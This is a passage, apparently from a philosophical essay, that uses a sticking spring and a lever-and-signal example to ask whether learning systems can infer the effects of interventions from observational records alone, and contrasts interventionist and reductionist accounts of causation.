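The researchers could then give some systems records that include the sticking spring, and give others reports of people pushing the needle. If the systems given the spring records answered correctly in both worlds, even about ways of moving the needle they had never encountered, then independencies among more variables would have been enough for them to infer the effects of an intervention. If only the systems given the reports succeeded, the spring records would not have been enough for this kind of system,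 though a better learner might still have inferred the effects from them.

The lever and the railway signal are a harder test. They always match, so records of normal running can't show which of them the trains respond to. An interventionist says there is a right answer, but the system can't learn it from those records. A reductionist has to either find further variables that determine the answer or deny that there is one. If an engineer sets the signal by hand, the trains will either stop or keep going, and the reductionist can add this result to the probabilities. If nobody ever does this, the two sides still disagree about whether there was anything for the system to learn.
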